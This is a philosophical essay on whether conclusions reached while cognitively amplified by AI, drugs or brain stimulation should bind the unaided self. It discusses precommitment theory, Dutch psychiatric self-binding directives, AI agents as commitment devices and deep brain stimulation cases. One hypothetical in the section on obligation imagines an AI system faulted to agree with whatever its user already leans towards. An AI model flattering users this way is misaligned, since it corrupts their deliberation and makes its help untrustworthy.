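# Can decisions made while cognitively amplified bind the unamplified self?

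## The question and what "binding" can mean

Cognitive amplification is the use of an AI system, a drug or a brain device to reason better than one could alone. The help usually ends, but the conclusions remain, whether a promise, an opinion or a new sense of what matters. Economists, philosophers and psychiatrists have long studied people who try to control their own later choices, mostly people who expect to be tempted, drunk or ill. Amplification reverses the usual situation, because the later person is healthy and sober and has only lost the extra help. The amplified self is the person while she has the help, and the unamplified self is the same person afterwards. The question is when the unamplified self should stand by the amplified self's conclusions if she can no longer explain the reasons for them.

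Suppose Ines, a pharmacist in her forties, takes three days off to go through her finances and her moral views with an AI system. She sleeps normally and nobody pressures her. By the third evening she has signed a pledge to give away a fifth of her income every year and sent the pledge to a charity that treats schoolchildren for parasitic worms. She has come to believe that this treatment raises the children's earnings when they grow up. She also now ranks the welfare of strangers above her family's financial security, which she had always put first.

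A week later, with the first payment due at the end of the month, she tries to explain all this to her brother and can't. She remembers that the argument seemed decisive, and she remembers some of its steps, but she cannot reconstruct it unaided well enough to judge it. The transcript runs to hundreds of pages, and when she reads parts of it, she can see what she concluded but not why the reasons convinced her.

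### Constraint, evidence and obligation

"Does the pledge bind her?" could mean several things. The pledge might be a constraint, so that something physical or legal stops Ines from choosing otherwise. It might be evidence, so that her having decided this way under those conditions is a reason to think the decision right. Or it might create an obligation, so that she owes someone the money whatever she now thinks of the idea.

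Philosophers have based accounts of commitment on each of these, or on something close to it, and Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) compares them. In the social theorist Jon Elster's constraint account, a person commits herself by acting now so that fewer options remain open later. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh treats an earlier decision more like a doctor's orders, which a patient sensibly follows because the doctor is better placed to weigh the case. Verbeek accepts much of this but thinks a decision can also create a new reason. In his example, a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to flip a coin and give Jane the treat if it lands tails. Once it does, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, although Jane is no more deserving than before.

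With small changes to the story, Ines's pledge can bind in any one of these three ways without binding in the other two. Suppose she had put the money into an irrevocable trust. A month later she finds that the whole argument depended on a misplaced decimal point, and the charity writes that it is happy to release her from the pledge. She no longer has any reason to think the gift wise, and she owes nothing, but the trust still pays out the money.

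If there were no trust and the pledge had never left her desk drawer, she could tear it up, and no charity would be counting on her. It is doubtful that she could owe it to herself, since she could apparently release herself at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* discusses this puzzle as the "paradox of self-release". Still, she gave the question three days with capable help, probably more than she has given any other decision about money, and it would be odd to give that deliberation no weight.

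To consider obligation on its own, suppose the charity received the pledge and, with Ines's knowledge, relied on it to hire a nurse. Ines then learns that the AI system had a fault that made it agree with whatever its users were leaning towards, so the three days are no evidence of whether a fifth is the right amount. Suppose too that no court will make her pay, which is roughly how the economist Thomas Schelling described American law on promised gifts in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). She may well still owe the charity something, at least until it has found another way to pay the nurse.

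The law is a poor guide to the other two senses. According to Schelling, a person cannot make a legally binding promise to herself, though lawyers were still debating a possible exception for psychiatric patients who consent in advance to compulsory treatment. Someone who gave money away in a fit of generosity cannot recover it by pleading that another self gave it, unless she can show mental incompetence. So Ines's legal position depends mainly on whether the money has been transferred, and hardly at all on how well she reasoned.

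### Ulysses and the usual assumption

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to restrict one's later choices or make some of them less attractive. The standard example is from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release.

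Economists took up the idea in the mid-1950s, from two directions. Schelling, writing in 1956, was interested in bargaining: a general who burns the bridges behind his own army makes his threat to stand and fight believable. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, turned the idea inward. His consumer stands at a date τ and picks the spending plan that maximises the integral, from 0 to T, of

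λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t]

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it brings, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far off t is. Strotz showed that this person will go on endorsing the same plan at every later date only if λ has the form k^t, which means discounting the future at a constant rate. With other weights, plans come apart. Say that satisfaction counts in full today, at 0.5 if it is a day away and at 0.4 if it is two days away. Between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after, the person prefers to wait, since 0.4 × 15 is 6 and 0.5 × 10 is only 5. When tomorrow arrives the comparison is 10 against 7.5, and the person takes the 10. Someone who sees this coming can precommit, by removing the tempting option or attaching a penalty to it. Otherwise he can settle for the best plan that he will in fact follow.

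Elster developed the self-control side into a general theory in 1979. His later chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists the motives for binding oneself as passion, preference change and time-inconsistency of the kind Strotz described. The methods are removing options, making them more expensive or slower to reach, and keeping oneself unaware of them.

Most of this work assumes that the self who does the binding foresees a later self who will judge worse. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional form of this assumption, in which precommitment is a cold decision that forestalls later hot ones. Verbeek's version of Ulysses is an office worker who must walk past a bar called the Sirens. He decides beforehand to go straight home because he does not trust how he will weigh beer against dinner once his friends start calling. On Verbeek's view,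 that distrust makes the early decision rational.

Strotz's model doesn't need the assumption that the binding self has better judgement. His later consumer knows as much as the earlier one and reasons as well, and differs only in the weights he gives to different dates, so Strotz could not say which of them should prevail. He considered someone who sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, and asked at which date that person is sovereign. He concluded that the question was hard because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, raises the same difficulty with a boy who takes a blanket off his bed while warm, to toughen himself, then wakes up cold in the night and curses his earlier self. It is not obvious that the boy judged better when he was warm. Precommitment theory can explain how to bind the later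 self, but unless the earlier self has better judgement, it gives the later self little reason to accept being bound.

### When the exceptional self does the binding

Before he hears the Sirens, Ulysses is both his ordinary self and the better judge. The enchantment lasts only as long as the song, and afterwards he is his ordinary self again and can confirm that the ropes were a good idea.

Ines's amplified self may have judged better, but only for three days, and her ordinary self has to live with the pledge. That ordinary self holds down a job, would pass any test of decision-making capacity (the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice), and expects to live another forty years. The amplified self will not return to confirm the decision unless Ines goes back to the AI, and then that self would be reviewing her own decision.

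Perhaps she signed the pledge on the third evening because she expected to stop following her own reasoning by the weekend. That would have the same form as Ulysses's order to his crew, except that she would be distrusting her normal judgement for the rest of her life. A friend whom she had asked to hold her to the pledge would want very good grounds before favouring three days of amplified judgement over forty years of normal judgement.

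Amplification can also be compared, less flatteringly, to exhilaration. In his 1982 lecture, Schelling lists the states in which bystanders discount what a person wants. He includes the drowsy, the sedated and the exhilarated, who are prone to bursts of selflessness and need restraint. He likens an exhilarated person to someone whose map of preferences is too brightly lit in places, which has the same effect as partial darkness. He also thinks others should stop a drunk from giving all his money away. Three days of superior reasoning and three days of intellectual exhilaration could feel much the same to Ines, so she cannot tell from her memory of great clarity which she had.

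The ordinary self is not a neutral judge either. Schelling notes that he is always awake when he writes about people who won't get out of bed, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented". The unamplified Ines will review the pledge at the end of the month, and she would keep a fifth of her income by dropping it.

### Losing an argument and rejecting it

Ines has only her earlier verdict on the argument, so she has not changed her mind about it. A person who disagrees with an earlier decision has looked at the reasons and found them inadequate, so she has two verdicts to compare. Even then, the earlier verdict may keep some force. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that a conflict with one's own earlier resolution might itself undermine the new, irresolute judgement.

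The difference matters for how much weight the old verdict should get. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of treating an adviser. One gives a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own. The other treats the adviser as a "guru" and adopts whatever the adviser would believe if she also had one's own extra evidence. Ines can't give the amplified self's conclusion the same weight as her own, because she doesn't have one. She can either defer to the amplified self, accepting its conclusion because of who reached it or how, without judging the reasons, or fall back on whatever she thought before.

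Ines's failure to reconstruct the argument is some evidence against it, and how much depends on the kind of argument it was. If it was long and hard, she might forget a sound argument of that sort nine times in ten and an unsound one nineteen times in twenty. Forgetting it then multiplies the odds that it was sound by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely changes them. If it was short, she might forget a sound one only one time in five but an unsound one four times in five, because only the flow of the conversation had held it together. In that case the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. People already reason like this informally. Few graduates doubt a theorem because they have forgotten its proof, and most people are right to worry when they can't recall why a salesman's offer seemed so good. If Ines recovers a step and sees that it fails, she has an ordinary disagreement with the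 argument, and these odds no longer matter.

Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that plans are useful to people with limited time and attention only if they resist reconsideration until new information turns up. Forgetting her reasons gives Ines no new information about the question she decided, which suggests she should leave it closed. But Verbeek's reason for this stability is the danger of last-minute mistakes under pressure, and Ines has most of a month and nobody pressing her. On den Hartogh's account, as Verbeek reports it, an earlier decision loses its authority once that danger has passed, or once the person has grounds to doubt that the earlier self was better placed to decide. The remaining question is whether the amplified self was better placed. Since Ines cannot inspect the reasons, she has to look at other evidence, such as how reliable the AI is on questions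 of this kind.

### Why the pledge, the belief and the values need separate answers

A commitment can outlive the reasons for it. Other people plan around a promise, and it would be little use to them if it lapsed whenever the promiser's opinion changed. Unlike a belief, a commitment can also be cancelled by another party with the standing to do so, and here the charity can release Ines. Losing the reasons becomes a problem when circumstances change. Schelling imagines a man who has bound himself never to smoke and then learns that he is terminally ill. He can see at once that his reason has gone. But if Ines's brother falls ill and needs money, she can't tell whether the argument for her commitment already allowed for such cases or whether this one defeats it.

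Ines's belief about the children's earnings is different, because she doesn't owe it to anyone and nobody can release her from it. Even if she had promised the charity to go on believing it, the promise would give her no reason to think it true. Of the three senses of binding, evidence is the one that matters here. Other people can find out whether treated children earn more, and she can read their findings without recovering any of her own argument.

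The new ranking of values is the hardest of the three to assess, because no study will show whether strangers should come before family. A case from Verbeek helps a little. Mark is eleven and finds girls repellent, but he has watched slightly older boys and expects his preferences to change. He has no reason to expect his judgement to get worse, so Verbeek thinks he should not bind himself to avoid girls. If Ines's old ranking gradually returns over the next year, she may be like Mark, whose values change while his judgement stays sound, or she may equally be like the man outside the bar. To tell which, she needs a standard for better and worse judgement about values, and the three days may have changed that standard too. Approval of the new ranking that comes from the change itself is self-validation and carries little weight. Disapproval based on the old ranking has a similar defect, since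 that ranking is what the argument was supposed to correct.

The three can also fail separately. A good study could refute the belief about earnings while Ines still owes the charity for the nurse, or she could go back to putting her family first and still keep paying for ten years.

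## Psychiatric self-binding directives

In the Netherlands, a psychiatric patient can sign a self-binding directive, a document in which she consents in advance to compulsory care during a later crisis. Doctors may then treat her over her own protests. Lawyers were still debating this exception when Schelling wrote about promises to oneself. Ethicists often call such a directive a Ulysses contract. Very few other countries provide for anything like it, and it is the clearest case of a legal system ranking a person's earlier decision above her later one. If anything in existing law could justify holding the unamplified Ines to what she decided with the AI, this directive should.

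### From signing to compulsory treatment

*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) uses the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician with bipolar disorder, to work out how a directive should operate. P has had about twenty hospital admissions. In one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat. When he is well he can describe how an episode begins: he talks fast, turns irritable and grandiose, goes travelling, lectures people about the Bible and wants to discuss philosophy. His family often notices and tells his clinical team. But at that stage P refuses treatment and seems to have things under control, so the doctors wait until he is much worse. Although he hates compulsory treatment, he has been asking for three years for it to start sooner.

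English law gives P no way to make that request binding. In the procedure Gergel and Owen propose, P drafts the directive while he is well, with a clinician who knows his history. He must have decision-making capacity at the time, nobody may pressure him, and the clinician must recommend the treatment in light of earlier episodes. P lists the behaviours that mark the start of an episode and can specify how many must appear before anyone acts.

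Once the signs on P's list appear, the team offers him the treatment. If he refuses, they immediately assess whether he has the capacity to decide this, using his list as evidence. Many people who talk fast about philosophy can still make decisions about medication, but P has told his doctors what it means when he does it. If they find that he lacks capacity, they may detain and treat him against his will. They follow the directive unless new clinical information has come up, and a tribunal or court oversees them in the usual way. P can revoke or rewrite the directive at any time, provided he has capacity.

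Mania suits this procedure because patients often lose capacity and then regain it. In one study that Gergel and Owen cite, 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment, and patients often recover it in about a month. The man who signed will therefore be able to say fairly soon whether the doctors did what he wanted. But the 97% figure covers only people who were already ill enough to be admitted. P wants help weeks before that, when impaired capacity is presumably less common.

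### The Dutch rules and why few people use them

Patients' organisations pushed for the Dutch law because they wanted a way to obtain compulsory treatment before the person became an immediate danger. Parliament provided for directives in 2008 and gave them a new legal basis in 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the current rules with those of Germany and England. Under the Dutch rules, anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can draft a directive with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must confirm that capacity. The directive must state the circumstances that activate it, the treatment, and the maximum duration. Before anyone can use it, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental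 health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) adds that to amend or revoke a directive, a patient must meet the same conditions as when she made it.

It has been less clear whether the patient must also have lost capacity when the directive takes effect. Gergel and Owen read the 2008 law as not requiring this. They cite a directive that authorised six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs, among them buying presents, inviting people to dinner and a "basic rejecting attitude". Ordinary holiday socialising might meet that test. The explanatory memorandum to a more recent Dutch draft bill, *Memorie van toelichting*, is stricter. Under it, the directive prevails when the patient resists and cannot reasonably weigh her own interests, and the clinician checks that the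 ordinary criteria for compulsory care are met. If those criteria must still be met, a directive would mainly save time and do little to lower the threshold that the patients' organisations had complained about.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people have completed a directive since 2008 and that doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Many professionals have never heard of the directives, and those who have often find the procedure too slow. A patient can deteriorate within days, but authorisation can take more than four weeks. The draft bill would require the judge to rule within three working days of receiving the request, and would allow temporary compulsory care in the meantime. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* describes the same trade-off throughout the 2020 law,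 whose rules for protecting patients' autonomy also bring them more bureaucracy.

There is very little experience of an earlier self overruling a later one under the law that permits it. Most of the evidence is about what people think of the idea.

### What patients say about being bound

In the largest survey, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to about 20,000 people in 2017. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies from 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 10% thought it was not, and most of the rest were neutral. Only 5.6% of those contacted, patients and carers together, completed a questionnaire, so the percentages may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general.

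Of the 565 people who explained their answer clearly enough to analyse, 82% favoured self-binding directives. Nearly nine in ten of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking, far more than mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. Some described becoming a different person, and one said the option "gives back the power to me".

Of the 65 who rejected the idea, about half raised practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Four in ten said their thinking during an episode can be valid, and as many objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and thought these periods moved life forward in ways that hospital could not.

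This last respondent is a counterexample to the usual view that everyone regrets their mania once it has passed. We can't tell from the survey how common such people are. It also had no question directly about binding someone who still has capacity. Respondents were asked whether a plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it "during an episode of illness", and most seem to have pictured an episode in which they could not decide properly. Only twelve of the 565 worried about doctors stepping in too early.

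Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert, all with first-hand experience of the Dutch system. Most interviewees liked the directives. One patient said that without a directive she would never be dangerous enough for anyone to admit her in time. Some directives apparently worked without being enforced, because reminding the patient what she had wanted was enough to keep her in treatment. But things also went wrong in ordinary ways. One woman had asked for medication immediately on admission but waited a week for it, because the outpatient team had not told the ward that her directive existed. Another patient's sister rang and correctly said that an episode was starting, but staff who had seen the patient the day before told her nothing was wrong.

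*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany. Germany has no specific law on self-binding, so they were mostly imagining how it would work. They too were largely favourable. One patient thought that compulsory treatment would feel different afterwards if he had asked for it: "I wanted to be tied up, so to speak". The participants' main worry about capacity was that assessors could wrongly find it present or absent, both when activating a directive and when a recovering patient wants to revoke it. They suggested having at least two psychiatrists assess capacity.

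Neither set of interviews used a representative sample. The Dutch patients had all chosen to sign, and the researchers found them through the patients' own clinicians. Still, van Melle and colleagues think it significant that people who had lived with enforceable directives did not raise objections common among ethicists, such as that a directive prevents people from changing their minds. This is some evidence against those objections, though people who feared being unable to change their minds would probably not have signed.

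### Binding someone who still has capacity

If P's doctors have to wait until he has lost capacity, they may again be too late, but if they can act sooner, they will sometimes detain a man who is able to decide for himself.

Some writers accept that consequence. Gergel and Owen quote Gallagher, who holds that the whole point of such a clause is that it stays irrevocable "even during a time when the declarant is technically competent". Others would let the person's long-term values outrank the ones she holds while ill, or would intervene once the risk is high enough, whatever her capacity. Gergel and Owen reject all these positions because they think a person with capacity must be free to decide about treatment, and therefore to revoke her directive. They address the timing problem by using P's list in the capacity assessment, so that doctors can recognise lost capacity earlier.

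That helps, but capacity is hardest to judge when the early signs appear, as stakeholders in all three countries told Scholten and colleagues. An assessor who relies heavily on the list may declare P incapable when he is only cheerful, and the directive would then bind a competent man. Giving the list little weight means waiting for clearer signs, as before.

The dispute is sharper for borderline personality disorder, a condition that brings rapid swings of emotion and strong impulses to self-harm. Some patients with this diagnosis come to Swedish emergency units and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they will not otherwise resist suicidal impulses. Psychiatrists sometimes go along with this, although Swedish mental health law has no provision for it. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality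 disorder* that psychiatrists should refuse, because these patients generally have capacity when they ask for compulsion and usually still have it in a crisis, when they may want to leave.

Lundahl and colleagues find no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide, and some reason to think that compulsion weakens their ability to cope with later crises. They also question the claim that the contract expresses what the patient really wants, because they see no reliable way to tell which of two conflicting wishes is authentic. Simply picking the written wish assumes what needs to be proved. People change their minds, and a new wish can be as authentic as an old one. If the old wish is enforced anyway, a competent patient may become "a prisoner of her previous self". They suspect that calling a wish authentic is often a more respectable way of saying that it has better consequences.

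Ines is even more clearly in the same legal position as these patients, since she isn't in crisis and no clinician has any reason to examine her. The argument about authenticity applies to her unchanged, but the argument about harmful treatment doesn't, because nobody proposes to lock her up or inject her with anything. Much weaker grounds might justify enforcement if it involved only an awkward conversation with a friend.

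The defenders' best answer appeared five years before the Swedish paper, in Gergel and Owen's discussion of mania. P knows both states from experience. Gergel and Owen call it self-contradictory to refuse him a directive in the name of his autonomy, because the refusal denies him the authority to say what is good for him. They also choose between his selves by which values last, rather than by which self makes the safer choices. His concern for his children and his own safety persists over decades, interrupted at times by mania. His relatives can see this as well as he can, which partly answers the worry about authenticity.

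It doesn't justify binding a competent person, and Gergel and Owen don't claim that it does. Lundahl and colleagues allow that directives may be acceptable for manic states in which people lose capacity. The two papers agree on the question that matters for Ines. The test of persistence over time would also count against her pledge, because the ranking of values she has held for decades puts her family first.

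Refusing to enforce a directive also overrules the person who signed it, but that doesn't show whether the person's earlier decision or later refusal should prevail.

### What Ines would need

P's directive has authority mainly because he has experienced both states, other people can recognise the trigger, and the assessor is neither P nor a party to the quarrel. An AI-assisted decision could have some of these features.

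When Ines signed, she knew her ordinary judgement well but had only three days' experience of her amplified judgement. P has better evidence, because he has repeatedly seen what happens when he acts on his manic judgement, and he compares the results in a state that he and everyone close to him regard as his normal one. Ines would come closer to this if she had made several large decisions with the AI and several without, lived with the results for a few years, and regretted the unaided ones far more. People who use AI for their work every day could build up such a record, but a single long weekend is too short.

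The end of an AI session is easy to identify, whereas one of the Dutch patients found it hard to say where normal excitement ended and hypomania began. But the end of a session shows only that Ines no longer has the AI's help. It doesn't predict disastrous decisions the way P's signs do. A useful trigger would have to be narrower. She might know that she panics about money after a large bill, and write that any attempt to cancel within a week of one should wait. That is ordinary precommitment, of the kind Elster describes, and would be just as sensible if she had never used an AI.

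A psychiatrist acting as the outside assessor would find that she has capacity, and the psychiatric procedure would stop there. Someone else would have to decide whether her amplified judgement about the gift was better than her present one, and no profession has an established test for that.

The rules on revocation make the difference plain. Under Gergel and Owen's rule, Ines could revoke a directive the morning after signing it, because she has capacity. Suppose instead that one copied the Dutch rule, and said that she could revoke only in the condition in which she had signed. P regains his capacity as the episode passes. Ines would regain hers only by going back to the AI, and if the company had withdrawn the model in the meantime she could never cancel at all. (Whatever she owes the charity for the nurse is a separate matter.)

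### AI agents as commitment devices

Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, proposes that AI agents help enforce people's earlier commitments. The paper starts from Schelling's picture of a person as several selves with competing aims. An AI agent acting for that person always serves one self over the others, by default whichever one typed the last instruction. Schrage would have people write their agents a charter in advance, with commitments that later instructions don't automatically override.

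In Schrage's example, a chief financial officer tells the agent that handles supplier contracts to flag any renewal that costs over 5% more before accepting it. At eleven one night she orders it to accept one anyway. The agent records that the order breaks her rule and shows her the conflict, without obeying or refusing. For important decisions Schrage adds a stronger check. The agent finishes the task but withholds the result until she changes an assumption, a criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off in her instructions, and confirming the order is not enough. The charter also allows her to reverse her earlier decisions, as long as she does it deliberately.

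Schrage offers no data on whether this improves anyone's decisions. The design is gentler than a psychiatric directive because the officer can still get her way, and it leaves a record she can learn from. It suits someone who knows she is tired at night and, like P or Verbeek's office worker, can foresee a weaker later self.

It would work less well for Ines. Suppose she gave her agent a charter on the third evening, and a month later she tells it to cancel the payment. The agent asks which assumption, criterion, constraint or trade-off has changed. As far as she can tell, none has. She no longer understands why she agreed, but the list has no place for that. She would have to invent a reason or leave the payment running, so the check would favour whichever self was better at writing reasons down.

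Schrage says that no sovereign self stands above the others, and he derives the charter's authority from how its author wrote it: reflectively, explicitly and at a distance from temptation. Ines's pledge would meet all three conditions, but so would a pledge she wrote in a state of calm, articulate exhilaration. When a conflict arises, the agent asks the person whether to enforce, which in practice means asking the self who is active at the time. She then judges her own case, assisted by an agent that has instructions from her other self.

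The agent could be given more power, but then its independence would matter a great deal. Dutch law divides the work between the clinician who helps to draft the directive, the psychiatrist who checks the trigger and the judge who authorises force. If Ines used one AI system throughout, it would have helped to produce the decision, kept the only full record of the reasons, and ruled on whether her doubts were good enough. Schrage suggests a second agent to argue against the system's conclusions, which would help if it did not share the first one's faults. Ines might do as well with a friend who could delay a cancellation for two weeks but not refuse it.

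## The Parkinson's patient whose judgement depended on his stimulator

Psychiatrists often wait weeks for a manic patient like P to recover before they can ask him, in a clear state of mind, what he wants. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues in the Netherlands, describes a patient whose doctors could restore his clear state of mind by adjusting a device. He was 62, had advanced Parkinson's disease, and had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years. In this treatment, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest, which doctors can adjust or switch off from outside the body. The current appears to quieten the nerve cells around the electrodes, and most of its effects fade within hours once it stops.

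The stimulation let him move about and look after himself, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his treatment. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors changed the stimulator's settings, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), retelling the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that some settings had once given him both movement and judgement, but that this range narrowed as the disease progressed until no setting did.

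The patient could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, mobile but manic. His doctors asked him to choose with the stimulator off, and he chose the ward. They then had him legally committed, as he wished, four years before the Dutch parliament provided for self-binding directives.

His case is unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* cites an estimate that about 4% of patients with electrodes in this part of the brain develop hypomania, a milder form of mania, and a better stimulator setting presumably exists for most of them.

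### Why the unstimulated man decided for both

The doctors needed consent from someone with decision-making capacity, and the patient had that capacity only when his stimulator was off. They could therefore establish that he should decide in that state without asking which state was the real him.

He was hardly a neutral judge, though, since he was lying in bed unable to move when they asked him. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon argues that this distress did not undermine the patient's competence, because neither desperation nor mild depression stops a person from understanding what a treatment will do. People of sound mind also differ about such trade-offs. Freud had painful mouth cancer for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he wanted to think clearly.

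Glannon therefore treats the choice as autonomous but paradoxical, because the man used his autonomy to give it up. The choice resembles an advance directive written in case of dementia, except that dementia removes a person's capacity gradually and permanently, whereas this man would lose his as soon as the stimulator was turned on and could regain it whenever someone turned the stimulator off. He wanted to be able to move, not to bind himself, and losing the ability to change his mind was a side effect.

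Because the loss is reversible, Glannon thinks the doctors must offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If he competently refuses that offer in advance, they must respect the refusal. This last step is hard to accept because the Dutch patient could reconsider only if somebody switched off the stimulator, whereas P can revoke his directive once an episode has passed. If the Dutch patient refused all later reviews, that refusal could bind him for the rest of his life.

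Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, reads the case instead as a conflict between autonomy and authenticity. The man was autonomous with the stimulator off, but Kraemer suggests he may have felt more like himself with it on, and may have chosen the ward for that reason. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not on anything the patient said about how he felt.

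Kraemer (2011), in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant*, discusses interviews with other patients who said similar things after receiving stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A 48-year-old accountant said that he had been "asleep" during his years of illness and now wanted his life back. His wife, who had nursed him, preferred him as he was before, "always nice and docile". A 38-year-old journalist could move far better than before her operation but had lost her passion for her work, and said she felt like a machine.

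Kraemer's suggestion about the Dutch patient could be right, but a man who couldn't bear being bedridden would have made the same choice. His doctors could have distinguished the two explanations by asking whether he would take a drug that let him move without making him manic. He would say yes if he tolerated the mania only so that he could move, but he might refuse if he felt most himself when manic.

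### Ruth, who is competent either way

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, call the Dutch patient's case a threshold effect, meaning that the device determines whether someone has the capacity to make a particular decision. Stimulation can restore capacity as well as remove it. In one of their invented cases, Margaret has epilepsy, and without stimulation her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should consult her with the device on. Meier and D'Sa recommend that whenever a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, her doctors try the other setting and ask again. The rule that gave the decision to the unstimulated man therefore favours whichever state a patient can decide in, whether or not it is her natural one.

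That rule gives no answer when a person is competent in both states but decides differently in each. Meier and D'Sa call this a supra-threshold effect. Their example is Ruth, also fictional, whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer and two surgical options. One operation would give her a stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste) and make her more comfortable, but would leave the cancer in place. In the other, which is longer and riskier, surgeons would try to remove the cancer. Ruth understands both options equally well whether the stimulator is on or off. When it is on, she finds the risks and long recovery of the second operation unacceptable, but when it is off, she feels she could manage that operation.

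The first answer shouldn't be dismissed just because a side effect produced it, since a cheerful patient can underestimate a hard recovery as easily as a gloomy one can exaggerate it. Ruth's two answers differ partly in how hard she expects recovery to be, and her surgeons could tell her how similar patients got on. They also differ in how much hardship she would accept for a chance of living longer, which other patients' results can't settle.

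### Five ways to handle the discrepancy

To find such cases, Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors cross-check the patient's decision by asking for it with the device on and again with it off, leaving time for the effects to build up or wear off. If the answers match, nothing more is needed. Meier and D'Sa describe five ways to proceed when they differ.

Doctors could follow the answer Ruth gives in the state she normally lives in. If her stimulator is usually on, she has the smaller operation. She will probably continue to accept that choice, since she will be recovering in the same state she made it in. But this assumes that her settings will stay the same. If her doctors later have to reduce the stimulation, she may prefer the bigger operation when it is too late to have it.

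Following her latest answer would give her the bigger operation, because the device was off at her second appointment. Clinics mostly work this way already, and it gives the patient the longest time to think. But the timing of her appointments may mean that her last answer happens to come from a state she has hardly lived in. Her earliest answer also depends on that timing, and she gives it when she knows least. Following the earliest answer would also require a new law, because under English law an earlier decision does not bind a patient who still has capacity.

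Doctors could also show Ruth her own reasoning from the other state. They would write down her decision and reasons word for word in one state, switch the device, and ask for both again. They would then show her what she said the first time and ask whether it changes her mind. To be fair to both states, they would have to switch the device back and show her the second set of reasons. This takes several appointments and may still end in disagreement. Patients often can't tell the effect of the current from their own thinking, and Ruth has no third state, neither stimulated nor unstimulated, from which to compare the two. A clinician could try to judge which answer better fits her life, but few clinicians know their patients that well. A relative might, though Ruth would have to agree to involve one, and relatives have views of their own, as the accountant's wife did.

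The remaining option is for the surgeons to change the plans they offer until Ruth picks the same one in both states. They might, for instance, combine the bigger operation with much more support during recovery. There are medical limits to how far they can do this, and if they keep adjusting the plans until her two choices match, she may be left with only one plan and no real choice.

Meier and D'Sa don't rank the five, because a ranking would depend on a theory of which preferences are authentic. They also haven't tried the procedure on patients, who could refuse to have their stimulators switched. For a decision as serious as Ruth's, the confrontation seems worth the extra appointments even if it ends in a tie, because she would at least learn which of her reasons change with the current.

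### Approval that comes from the change itself

When Ruth reads her earlier reasons, she may find them weak only because the current has changed what she finds convincing. The same difficulty arises when an intervention changes someone's values and she then approves of the result. Varelius (2019), in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, describes a fictional art director, Kelly, who uses a brain technology to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful. It works but also changes her personality in ways she hadn't foreseen. Kelly is delighted with her new self, but her husband Larry suspects that she approves only because the procedure made her. Varelius calls a procedure that causes its recipient to approve of its results self-validating.

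Some philosophers side with Larry. Varelius quotes Witt, who argues that when brain stimulation makes a patient approve of his changed personality, the approval is not his own, because he didn't reach it by independent deliberation. Varelius replies with a story about Larry. A few years earlier, Larry had given up junk food, taken up jogging and yoga, and started sleeping eight hours a night. These habits also changed his brain and personality in ways he hadn't expected, and he was just as pleased with the result. Nobody would deny that Larry's approval was his own, so Varelius concludes that Kelly's can be her own too.

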